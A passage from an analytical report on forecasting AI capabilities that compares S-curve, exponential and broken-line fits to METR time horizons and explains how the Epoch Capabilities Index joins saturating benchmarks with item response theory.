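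growth rate of f = k − [σ(x − α) + σ(x − 2α) + … + σ(x − kα)]

Every term in the brackets only rises with time, so the growth rate can only fall, from k at the start to 0 at the end, for any number of technologies and any spacing between them. Anyone who models progress as a product of bare logistics has therefore assumed a slowdown before fitting any data.

It also implies, oddly, that technologies that do not exist yet already contribute their maximum to growth, because a logistic that starts near zero grows at its full proportional rate long before its inflection. Reasoning training, for example, would have been contributing its maximum at the time of GPT-2. The proportional growth rate of such a product also cannot increase, whereas METR's trend has become steeper since 2024.

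The model that Ge and colleagues actually fitted avoids this for reasoning, because the factor 1 + γ₂ · r starts at 1 instead of 0. Its growth rate, in units of the reasoning curve's width, is

γ₂ · r · (1 − r) / (1 + γ₂ · r)

This is close to zero before reasoning arrives, rises as reasoning spreads, and returns to zero when r reaches its ceiling. The table compares the two kinds of product for three technologies with inflections at times 6, 12 and 18. In the last column each technology eventually multiplies capability by 100. A growth rate of 0.69 means one doubling per unit of time.

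| Time | Growth rate, bare logistics | Growth rate, factors of the form 1 + 99 · r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 18 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With bare logistics, the growth rate falls at every inflection. If each factor instead starts at 1, as in the product form derived earlier, the growth rate stays fairly steady as long as new factors keep arriving, then collapses within a few units of the last midpoint.

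The fitted model has one factor of each kind. Its base factor is a bare logistic, whose growth rate can only fall, and its reasoning factor allows one burst of growth. The burst peaks when reasoning has multiplied capability by √(1 + γ₂), which is halfway through its rise on a logarithmic scale and always before the inflection of r. If the fitted model is right, the doubling time was already lengthening before 6 June 2026. The model plateaus after the burst because it has only two terms, so the data can affect only the plateau's date and height.

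### Stated aims and limits

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. All their tests are in-sample, which they call unavoidable with so few models. They say that their theory depends on the multiplicative assumption, which still needs validation, and that their two components leave out other sources of progress, such as better data, because developers publish too little about them.

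The modest version of their claim has independent support. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, tried four curves for how AI ability grows over time: a straight line, an accelerating quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. All four fit METR's results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

They interpret extending METR's straight trend line as predicting that breakthroughs will keep coming often enough to sustain it. They consider this a reasonable but not guaranteed extrapolation from the past decade, and leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive.

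### The readings that followed

Evidence against the single S-curve appeared almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after GPT-5.1 Codex Max, had a horizon of nearly five hours on the original tasks, above any ceiling the curve could plausibly have. METR had published that estimate by 29 January 2026, eleven days before the date on the preprint, but Opus 4.5 is not among the 15 models. The estimate's confidence interval was too wide for it to refute the curve by itself.

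The next measurements were much higher. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Both measurements use the larger Time Horizon 1.1 task set, on which GPT-5's horizon is 55% higher than on the old set and Opus 4.5's is 11% higher. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon were also 55% higher on the new set, it would be nearly 8 hours on the old one, about twice the fitted ceiling.

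The seven-month exponential was also too low, though by less. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of about 5 hours, it gives 6½ hours at the release of Opus 4.6. That is a little over half the measured horizon, and the gap is about the usual error in a single horizon measurement. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports its author's forecast, which had allowed for a faster trend. The median for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours, but Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February.

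Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave the paper first place in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Second place went to forecasts that repeatedly showed yearly additions of solar power levelling off, and third to United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates stabilising. He accepts that exponentials end but disputes that they end just when someone is analysing them. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, which assumes the trend will last about as long again as it already has.

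Alexander's criticism is fair when applied to the single S-curve, because the next models passed its ceiling. It applies less well to the two-part model, which allows growth to continue for longer and at least specifies what drives it. Alexander asks anyone who predicts a plateau to explain what will cause it. Ge and colleagues name the cost of scaling as the cause for base models, but they infer the height and date of both ceilings from the shape of the series, not from evidence about budgets, chips or training data.

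They later published the argument as a position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference held in July 2026, changing the title from a question to *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract repeats the earlier claims almost word for word, including that the inflection has already passed, and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. By the time the conference met, METR had measured horizons several times the single curve's ceiling.

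### After July 2026

The two-part model is harder to judge because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. We can't use earlier readings to choose between them, but those readings can show that both were too low. A line that starts from GPT-5.1 Codex Max and doubles every seven months reaches only 5.6 hours by early July, and Opus 4.6 had passed that in February.

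The model also puts an upper bound on the horizon. On 6 June 2026 reasoning is at half its ceiling, so the horizon is γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂/2), where b is base capability as a fraction of its limit. The final level is γ₁ · (1 + γ₂), which is less than 2/b times as high. Base capability passed its midpoint in 2024, so b is above ½ and the final level is less than four times the horizon on that date. If the model tracks the seven-month line, the horizon is then about 5.2 hours and the ceiling is below 21 hours. If base capability had by then reached 90% of its limit, the ceiling would be below 12 hours. Mythos Preview's reading, from a month before the inflection, is above the 12-hour bound and not far from the 21-hour one.

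No later measurement on the same tasks cleanly tests the projections. Nguyen and Fithian note that the series ends with Mythos Preview in May 2026. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers the period after the projections diverge, but it adds much longer tasks, so its horizons are not on the same scale as those Ge and colleagues used to fit their curves. Newsroom America reports that the update found some capabilities still improving exponentially, which counts against a general plateau in the second half of 2026.

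The speed-up that METR found inside Anthropic also counts against a reasoning inflection. The models behind it include three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October 2026, after the supposed inflection, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The main cause it identified was AI's own help with research, and the two-part model has no term for that.

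The evidence for a slowdown comes from ordinary work. The gap Naam finds between METR's trend and OpenAI's internal tasks, at 80% success, widened from June to October 2026. That timing fits a reasoning inflection in June, but four months of data from one company, at a different success rate, can't settle whether one occurred.

Progress may also slow without reaching a plateau. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on the January update, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning already takes a large share of computing power. As in the two-part model, the effect of reasoning training fades, but the trend returns to its earlier rate instead of stopping.

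## Joining saturating benchmarks into one index

Ge and colleagues fitted S-curves to capability because they expected its drivers to run out. Benchmark scores follow an S-curve even if capability growth never slows, because a benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a model's score is the percentage it solves. The score stays near 0% while the problems are too hard for every model, climbs as models become able to solve them, and levels off near 100% once they can solve almost all of them.

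### From zero to saturation

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, went through this whole cycle in 14 months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of the model of that name, gives 98%. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in June, so the 5% isn't strictly comparable with the later scores. The corrected set has 43 problems, so GPT-6 Astra missed only one, and that is the most a later model can gain.

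ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, saturated in about six months, while Epoch AI puts the usual time at one to three years. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September the foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% using the same software for every developer's model, and at 99.9% using software with features that OpenAI had designed. OpenAI quoted only the higher figure in its announcement. Both scores are for the same model on the same day, so part of any rise on a benchmark can come from a better set-up.

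A simple formula describes the shape. Let C be a model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. Then

score = σ(α · (C − D)), with σ the logistic function, as before

A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If ability rises by v units a year, the score follows a logistic curve in calendar time with a width of 1/(α · v) years. But the score also follows an S-curve if ability growth speeds up or slows down. The table shows ability in three such cases, with the score in brackets, for a benchmark with D = 0 and α = 1.

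| Year | Steady ability | Accelerating ability | Slowing ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −4 (2%) | −4 (2%) | −4 (2%) |
| 2 | −2 (12%) | −3.5 (3%) | −0.5 (38%) |
| 4 | 0 (50%) | −2 (12%) | 2 (88%) |
| 6 | 2 (88%) | 0.5 (62%) | 3.5 (97%) |
| 8 | 4 (98%) | 4 (98%) | 4 (98%) |

After year 8 the score has almost no room to rise in any column, although in the accelerating case ability is growing faster than ever. Extrapolating the score would give a forecast of a plateau in every case, which would be correct for the score but wrong for ability.

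### The item response model

Examiners have long had to compare students who sat different exams. Their method, item response theory, estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, using the students who answered several of the same questions. The two-parameter version is the formula above, with a difficulty and a slope (which examiners call discrimination) for every question. Writing s for the score, the formula rearranges to

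ln(s/(1 − s)) = α · (C − D)

The log-odds of a model's score are linear in its ability, so the scores of two models of known ability are enough to place a new test on the index, and one score on a test already placed is enough to place a new model.

Suppose four models, W, X, Y and Z, come out a year apart, and not every model has a measured score on every test. Brackets mark missing scores filled in with the fitted formula.

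| | W, year 1 | X, year 2 | Y, year 3 | Z, year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test A | 12% | 50% | 88% | (98%) |
| Test B | (12%) | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Test C | (0%) | (0%) | 5% | 50% |
| Ability | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Setting test A's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale. Ability is then the log-odds on A, which is −2 for W, 0 for X and 2 for Y. X and Y also took test B, where their log-odds are −1 and 0. Log-odds on B therefore rise by 0.5 per unit of ability and reach zero at an ability of 2, so B has a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 2. Z never took A, but its 73% on B is a log-odds of 1, which puts its ability at 2 + 1/0.5 = 4. From the scores of Y and Z on test C, C has a slope of about 1.5 and a difficulty of 4.

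Each benchmark's row traces part of a different S-curve, and A saturates before scores on C have properly started to rise. The ability row rises in a straight line, by 2 a year. Averages of the raw scores would not have shown this. Y's average is only 9 points higher than X's (48% on three tests against 39% on two), although Y beat X by 38 points on A and 23 on B.

The example has eight scores and eight unknowns (four abilities, plus a slope and a difficulty for each of tests B and C), so the fit is exact and no score is left over to check it. If Y had scored 45% on test B instead of 50%, the same steps would give B a slope of 0.4 and a difficulty of 2.5, and Z an ability of 5. Growth in the last year would be 3 instead of 2, so a five-point change in one score would look like a 50% acceleration.

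### The Rosetta Stone paper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, because developers rarely publish results question by question. Its authors work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also funded the research. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared error in the scores, with a small penalty on large values. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

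Release dates play no part in the fit, but the estimated ability of the best models rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. To give these numbers a meaning, Ho and colleagues fitted METR's time horizons with

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

They fitted this on about 60% of the models that also have a METR horizon and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough models in common with METR, the median explained 62%. The held-out models were chosen at random from the same period, so this doesn't test forecasting. A rise of 0.55 units in a year corresponds to a time horizon 7.6 times as long, or a doubling time of about four months.

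Ho and colleagues ran one forecasting test. They extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, a date they picked as the worst one for a forecaster. The extended trend slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Small misses on this scale can be large in other units, though. A gap of 0.2 units, about the spread of the ten best models, corresponds to a factor of two in the time horizon.

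The method can also divide progress between larger training runs and better algorithms. Among models that share data and training methods but differ in size, ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated that slope from three families of Meta's Llama models and subtracted the effect of size from the frontier models' progress. This left about 0.3 of the 0.55 units a year, equivalent to cutting the computing power needed for the same ability to a sixth each year. The division is very uncertain, because the estimates from the three families range from no reduction in computing power to a fiftyfold reduction each year.

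They also looked for a change in speed by fitting two straight lines, with the date where they join left free. The best fit put the break in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after, 1.95 times as fast. That is just short of the factor of two they required to report an acceleration. In simulations, the procedure usually detected a real doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulated histories that had none. The break falls five months before o1-preview, so it could reflect a driver that was already at work before the reasoning models, or an error in the date.

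### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The ECI uses the same formula but estimates a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the scale is then stretched to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where a benchmark separates models well.

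The table shows some of the models that set a record on release, from data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
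| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The frontier rose by 36 points in a little over three years. Record-setting models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, while reasoning models have gained about 14 a year since September 2024. Tests comparing different curves on the index favour a separate line for each kind of model.

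The line for reasoning models has passed a short test on new data. Extended to 3 September 2026, it gives 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which began rolling out that day, scored 166. The test covers only one model, less than three months after the last record in the fitted data. For the end of 2026, the line gives 169.9, with an interval of 166.2 to 176.3.

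Steady growth on the index can look different on individual benchmarks. WeirdML, which tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual data, and the original ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the index but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At a steady 14 points a year, that is two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

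### Units and straight lines

Benchmark scores don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is therefore set by convention. A growth rate of 14 points a year has no meaning on its own, but the ratio of 14 to 6 doesn't depend on the convention. That ratio is still uncertain because the interval for GPT-4 extends to the index score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, so the early growth rate is poorly known.

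Even the straightness of the line depends on a choice. Define a new ability θ = e^C and a new difficulty d = e^D. The formula becomes

score = θ^α / (θ^α + d^α)

Using θ instead of C predicts exactly the same scores, so no set of benchmark results could show which of them really measures ability. If C rises along a straight line, θ grows exponentially. If the formula holds, the straight line also means that the odds of success on any one benchmark grow by a constant factor each year. When C rises 14 points a year, the odds grow about 19-fold a year on ARC-AGI and threefold on WeirdML.

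The choice of units affects some signs of S-curves and regimes in the index but not others. An abrupt change in the growth rate remains a kink under any smooth change of units, and if ability stopped rising, the line would be flat on every scale. But a change of units can create or remove a gradual bend, so a forecaster who sees the index curving gently towards a ceiling needs another reason to believe in the ceiling.

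The conversion from index points to more familiar units can drift. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. Starting from GPT-4's horizon of four minutes, that rule gives Claude Opus 4.6, at 155 points, a horizon of 3.6 hours, but METR measured about 12 hours. Error in GPT-4's index score could account for a factor of two, but probably not for the whole gap.

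### Few links and selected tests

Joining two benchmarks depends on the models that took both, and there are often few of them. Developers tend to stop reporting a test once their models saturate it, and they rarely run old models on new tests. Ho and colleagues have about five scores for every number they estimate, far more than in the example with four models, but scores are scarcest at the frontier. Anthropic maintains an internal version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Too few scores connect it to Epoch's data for its values to be comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

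Epoch AI estimates all scores together, so new data can also change old ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in an earlier edition of the table and 162.5 in the September edition. That 1.5-point difference equals more than a month of progress at the recent pace, so forecasters who want to test a prediction need to save the edition they used to make it.

Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that current models have not saturated, but these can also bias the estimates. Almost every score on a new and very hard benchmark is near zero, where the curve is flat, so the scores provide little information about where it will rise. Ho and colleagues think their fit therefore overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The first model to do well on such a benchmark would then be overrated until more scores came in. Some benchmark developers also discard every question that current models answer correctly.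 Because some correct answers are lucky, this lowers those models' scores on the remaining questions and makes the next model look better than it should by comparison.

The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Reinforcement learning, the newest driver of progress, works best on these subjects, so the index may overstate how much this method has contributed to AI in general. Epoch AI found no acceleration in a separate index made from WeirdML V2, which allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. But Epoch had only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, too few to rule out an acceleration.

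A single number also hides differences between models. GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index at 166, but Lee gives it 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better on GeoBench. A high index also doesn't guarantee good performance at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

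### A saturated test or a saturated driver

A benchmark saturates when ability has moved beyond its hardest problems, while a driver saturates when it stops adding to ability. Either can make a chart go flat, and we can tell them apart by looking at tests of different difficulty together. Suppose a fifth model follows Z in the earlier example.

| | Z, year 4 | Year 5 if ability stops at 4 | Year 5 if ability reaches 6 |
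| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test A | 98% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Test B | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| Test C | 50% | 50% | 95% |

Test A can't distinguish the two cases. If tests B and C both stall well below 100%, ability has probably stopped rising. The evidence is weaker if many problems are faulty, because wrong answer keys can cap a score at, say, 90%. It is weaker still if only one test stalls, since developers may have stopped training for that kind of task.

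By year 5 in the right-hand column, all three tests are close to saturation, and tracking further progress would require a harder one. An index joined from saturated tests has no ceiling in principle but loses precision at the top, as METR's time horizons did in May 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is good evidence that the drivers of progress in mathematics had not run out by September 2026, but scores on that test must now flatten, so they won't show whether the drivers have run out since.

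The index can also measure the effect of a single driver if developers release a model both with and without it. In Epoch AI's September table, DeepSeek's base model V3 has 133.1 points and its reasoning version, R1, has 139.7. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The one that answers directly has 139.0 points and the one that reasons first has 144.8. Reasoning added 6.6 points in one pair and 5.7 in the other, although Alibaba's direct-answer version started about 6 points above V3. Equal steps on the index correspond roughly to equal factors in the time horizon, so the similar gains are more consistent with reasoning multiplying capability than with it adding a fixed amount. This evidence is weak because there are only two pairs and each score has an interval of several points.

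Similar pairs from 2026 would show whether the gain from reasoning is shrinking, and a series of models without reasoning would show whether base capability has levelled off. Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, because Epoch counts every later model as a reasoning model. The table contains some later models that answer directly, though, and Alibaba's scored 1.4 points above GPT-4.5, well within the error of either score.

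## Tests of rival curves on the same AI data

Analysts have fitted rival curves to the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons. Most compared how closely the curves match past data. Epoch AI also tested how well each curve predicted the results of models released after those it was fitted to.

### Epoch AI's eight curves

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2. In each curve, t is the number of years since the first model in the data.

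| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | constant within each group |
| Broken line | one line, or two that meet | constant, or one change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) | rises very slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by equal amounts each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | rises |
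| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | rises by a constant factor each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI tested eight curves, none of them an S-curve, and allowed the last five to bend only upward. Its study could therefore detect an acceleration, but it did not test whether stacked S-curves forecast better than an exponential trend.

To imitate forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to a cut-off date, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated this. It measured the root mean square error for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose six months in advance as the main comparison. It did this on four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the broad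 conclusions were the same in all four.

The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In Epoch AI's September 2026 edition of the ECI, for example, the reasoning line begins 4.7 points above the other line on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier pace.

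To find which curves forecast nearly as well as the best one, Epoch AI repeated the ranking many times, leaving out one observation or a short stretch of data each time, and kept any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of the repeats. On each measure, several accelerating curves forecast well, so Epoch AI says it cannot pin down a precise growth rate. A trend split into two straight lines implies steady progress from now on, while a hyperbola implies an explosion, and six-month forecasts are too short to distinguish them reliably.

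A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2, the only measure that did not accelerate. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that test's restrictive conditions, but the test also has few early scores. The three measures that did accelerate mainly cover programming and mathematics, and progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

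### Forecasts made before the break

The reasoning split has the benefit of hindsight that forecasters in early 2024 lacked, because its label only makes sense once reasoning models exist. Epoch AI assigned the labels by hand. In the September edition, it counts every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, except for seven it names, and every later model as reasoning.

Some of the test's fits ended before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024. The earliest cut-off was January 2024 for the time horizon and June 2024 for the ECI. At those cut-offs the reasoning line had no data, so the split was the same as a single line and could not have forecast any better. Epoch AI ranks curves by their average error over all cut-offs, so the ranking combines these early forecasts with the later ones.

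The published scores allow a small out-of-sample test. The data are the scores of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's September 2026 edition, plus an earlier Epoch AI score of 118.6 for GPT-3.5. Each forecast in the table is for the best ECI score about six months after the last model in the fit.

| Last model in the fit | Forecast for | Single line | Reasoning line | Actual best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
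| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | December 2024 | 131.3 | no data | 142.7 |
| o1, December 2024 | June 2025 | 139.1 | 153.7 | 147.5 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | December 2025 | 148.5 | 155.5 | 155.1 |

The June 2024 forecast was more than 11 points too low, or about ten months of progress at the later pace. An accelerating curve would not necessarily have done better. Growth up to then had slowed slightly overall, so fitting those six scores with a quadratic that cannot bend downward gives the same straight line.

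Six months later, the reasoning line was fitted to only two models, and its forecast was 6 points too high, while the single line's was 8 points too low. The reasoning line did not forecast accurately until nine months after the first reasoning model, when there were five such models to fit. The single line's forecast was still 6.6 points too low then, because slow progress before 2024 lowered it. These calculations use Epoch AI's later, revised scores, so a forecaster at the time would have had somewhat different numbers.

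Splitting the data into regimes therefore helped once the new regime was well under way, and the pace has held since, up to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But the two lines don't show when a third might begin, and a forecaster who relied on them through another change would repeat the error of June 2024.

### When the trend changed, and by how much

Estimates of the break that do not use the reasoning label mostly place it before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two joined lines to the 17 models that set an ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025, estimating the join date from the data. In the best fit, the lines join on 8 April 2024 and growth rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The interval for the join date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the release of o1-preview.

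The two joined lines have an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for a single line. Lower is better, and the difference gives an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the joined lines. There are only 17 data points, and the small-sample correction that Burg and Ausubel used for chips reduces the ratio to about 4 to 1. Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, and the joined lines had the better AIC in 90% of the samples.

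One of the 17 models probably has the wrong date. The table gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.3 points in May 2024, but in the September 2026 edition the May 2024 version has 127.2 points and the September 2024 version has 132.7. Refitting the lines without this error moves the join to early May 2024 and raises the speed-up to about 2, so Epoch AI's conclusion still holds.

The same analysis puts the break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, with a speed-up of only 40%. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, found an earlier break. It fitted two joined lines to the logarithm of the horizons, and these scored better than a single line on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC does. Its author then repeated the fit thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. The median break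 was in April 2024, and 90% fell between January 2023 and May 2024. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, also found a break in early 2024, but with a slope more than seven times as steep after it as before.

| Estimate | Series | Break | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, joined lines | ECI | April 2024 | 1.85 times |
| Epoch AI, joined lines | METR horizons | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
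| *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* | METR horizons | April 2024 | not given |
| Korenblit | METR horizons | early 2024 | 7.7 times |
| Epoch AI, reasoning split | ECI | September 2024, by label | 2.3 times |

METR itself does not estimate a break. By its doubling times, progress since 2024 has been 2.2 times as fast as over the whole series, which includes the fast years, so this ratio understates how much faster progress has been since 2024 than before.

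A break in spring 2024 is hard to attribute to reasoning models. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that several models without long chains of reasoning were already on the faster trend, but still concludes, from a separate line for each kind of model, that reasoning was responsible. Commenters suggested that laboratories had begun using more reinforcement learning before they released models that reason at length, and pointed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering when it came out in June 2024.

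The ECI scores fit the commenters' timing. The best non-reasoning score rose only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, but about 11 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI's rate of 6 points a year for these models therefore averages a near standstill and a period almost as fast as the reasoning trend. The standstill is as uncertain as GPT-4's score, but the fast period came before most of the reasoning models.

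This makes it harder to tell which driver the split reflects. Epoch AI concedes that the division is not clean, because more computing power for answering questions, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months. If the driver was reinforcement learning in general, it began before it had a recognisable label.

Part of the change may also come from the measurements. When METR replaced its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while those for recent models rose. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that the ECI and the time horizons may share an artefact of this kind, because benchmark designers choose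 tests with current models in mind. If so, the two series do not independently confirm each other.

*BRIDGE* (2026) provides a partial check. It estimates task difficulty from model results on several benchmarks and converts difficulty into human time. It again finds an exponential trend, with the 50% horizon doubling about every six months. The conversion assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this does not hold for METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes.

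### Four curves in a Bayesian model

METR estimates each model's horizon and then fits a line through the results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does both steps in one Bayesian item response model, so uncertainty about the horizons carries over into the trend. The model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as difficult for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

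The author tried four curves for how ability rises with release date, using METR's data up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Ability in this model corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so the linear curve means the time horizon grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1). The quadratic and power-law curves allow growth in ability to accelerate, and the saturating curve is an S-curve with a ceiling.

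All four curves fit the data almost equally well. Each had a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the result) of 0.067, and they also scored similarly on a test that predicts each result from the others. That test leaves out single results rather than all the models after some date, so it is weak evidence of how well the curves forecast. Their forecasts differ by years. The table gives the mean dates when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Some forecasters use the 125-year threshold for AI that can automate coding.

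| Curve | One month | 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The first three curves differ by ten months at the nearer threshold and by more than two and a half years at the further one. The saturating curve levels off before reaching either. The author concludes that a forecaster's prior beliefs about the shape of growth largely determine the forecast.

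The fitted power law bends upward, which the author takes as evidence against growth slower than exponential. An S-curve fits about as well because it also bends upward until its midpoint, so it can match a recent acceleration and still level off later. The data therefore give some evidence about the pace so far, but very little about whether a ceiling is near.

A METR researcher replied that the series goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that the more curved shapes would probably fit those years badly. The author refitted all four curves to the longer series, and their scores were closer together than before. All four fit poorly around a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since none of them allows an abrupt change of pace. The author did not run a broken line because the computation takes a long time. Korenblit later added one and mixed it with the linear curve, using the weights that best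 predicted left-out data. The broken line received 64% of the weight, but Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win" because the two fit almost equally well.

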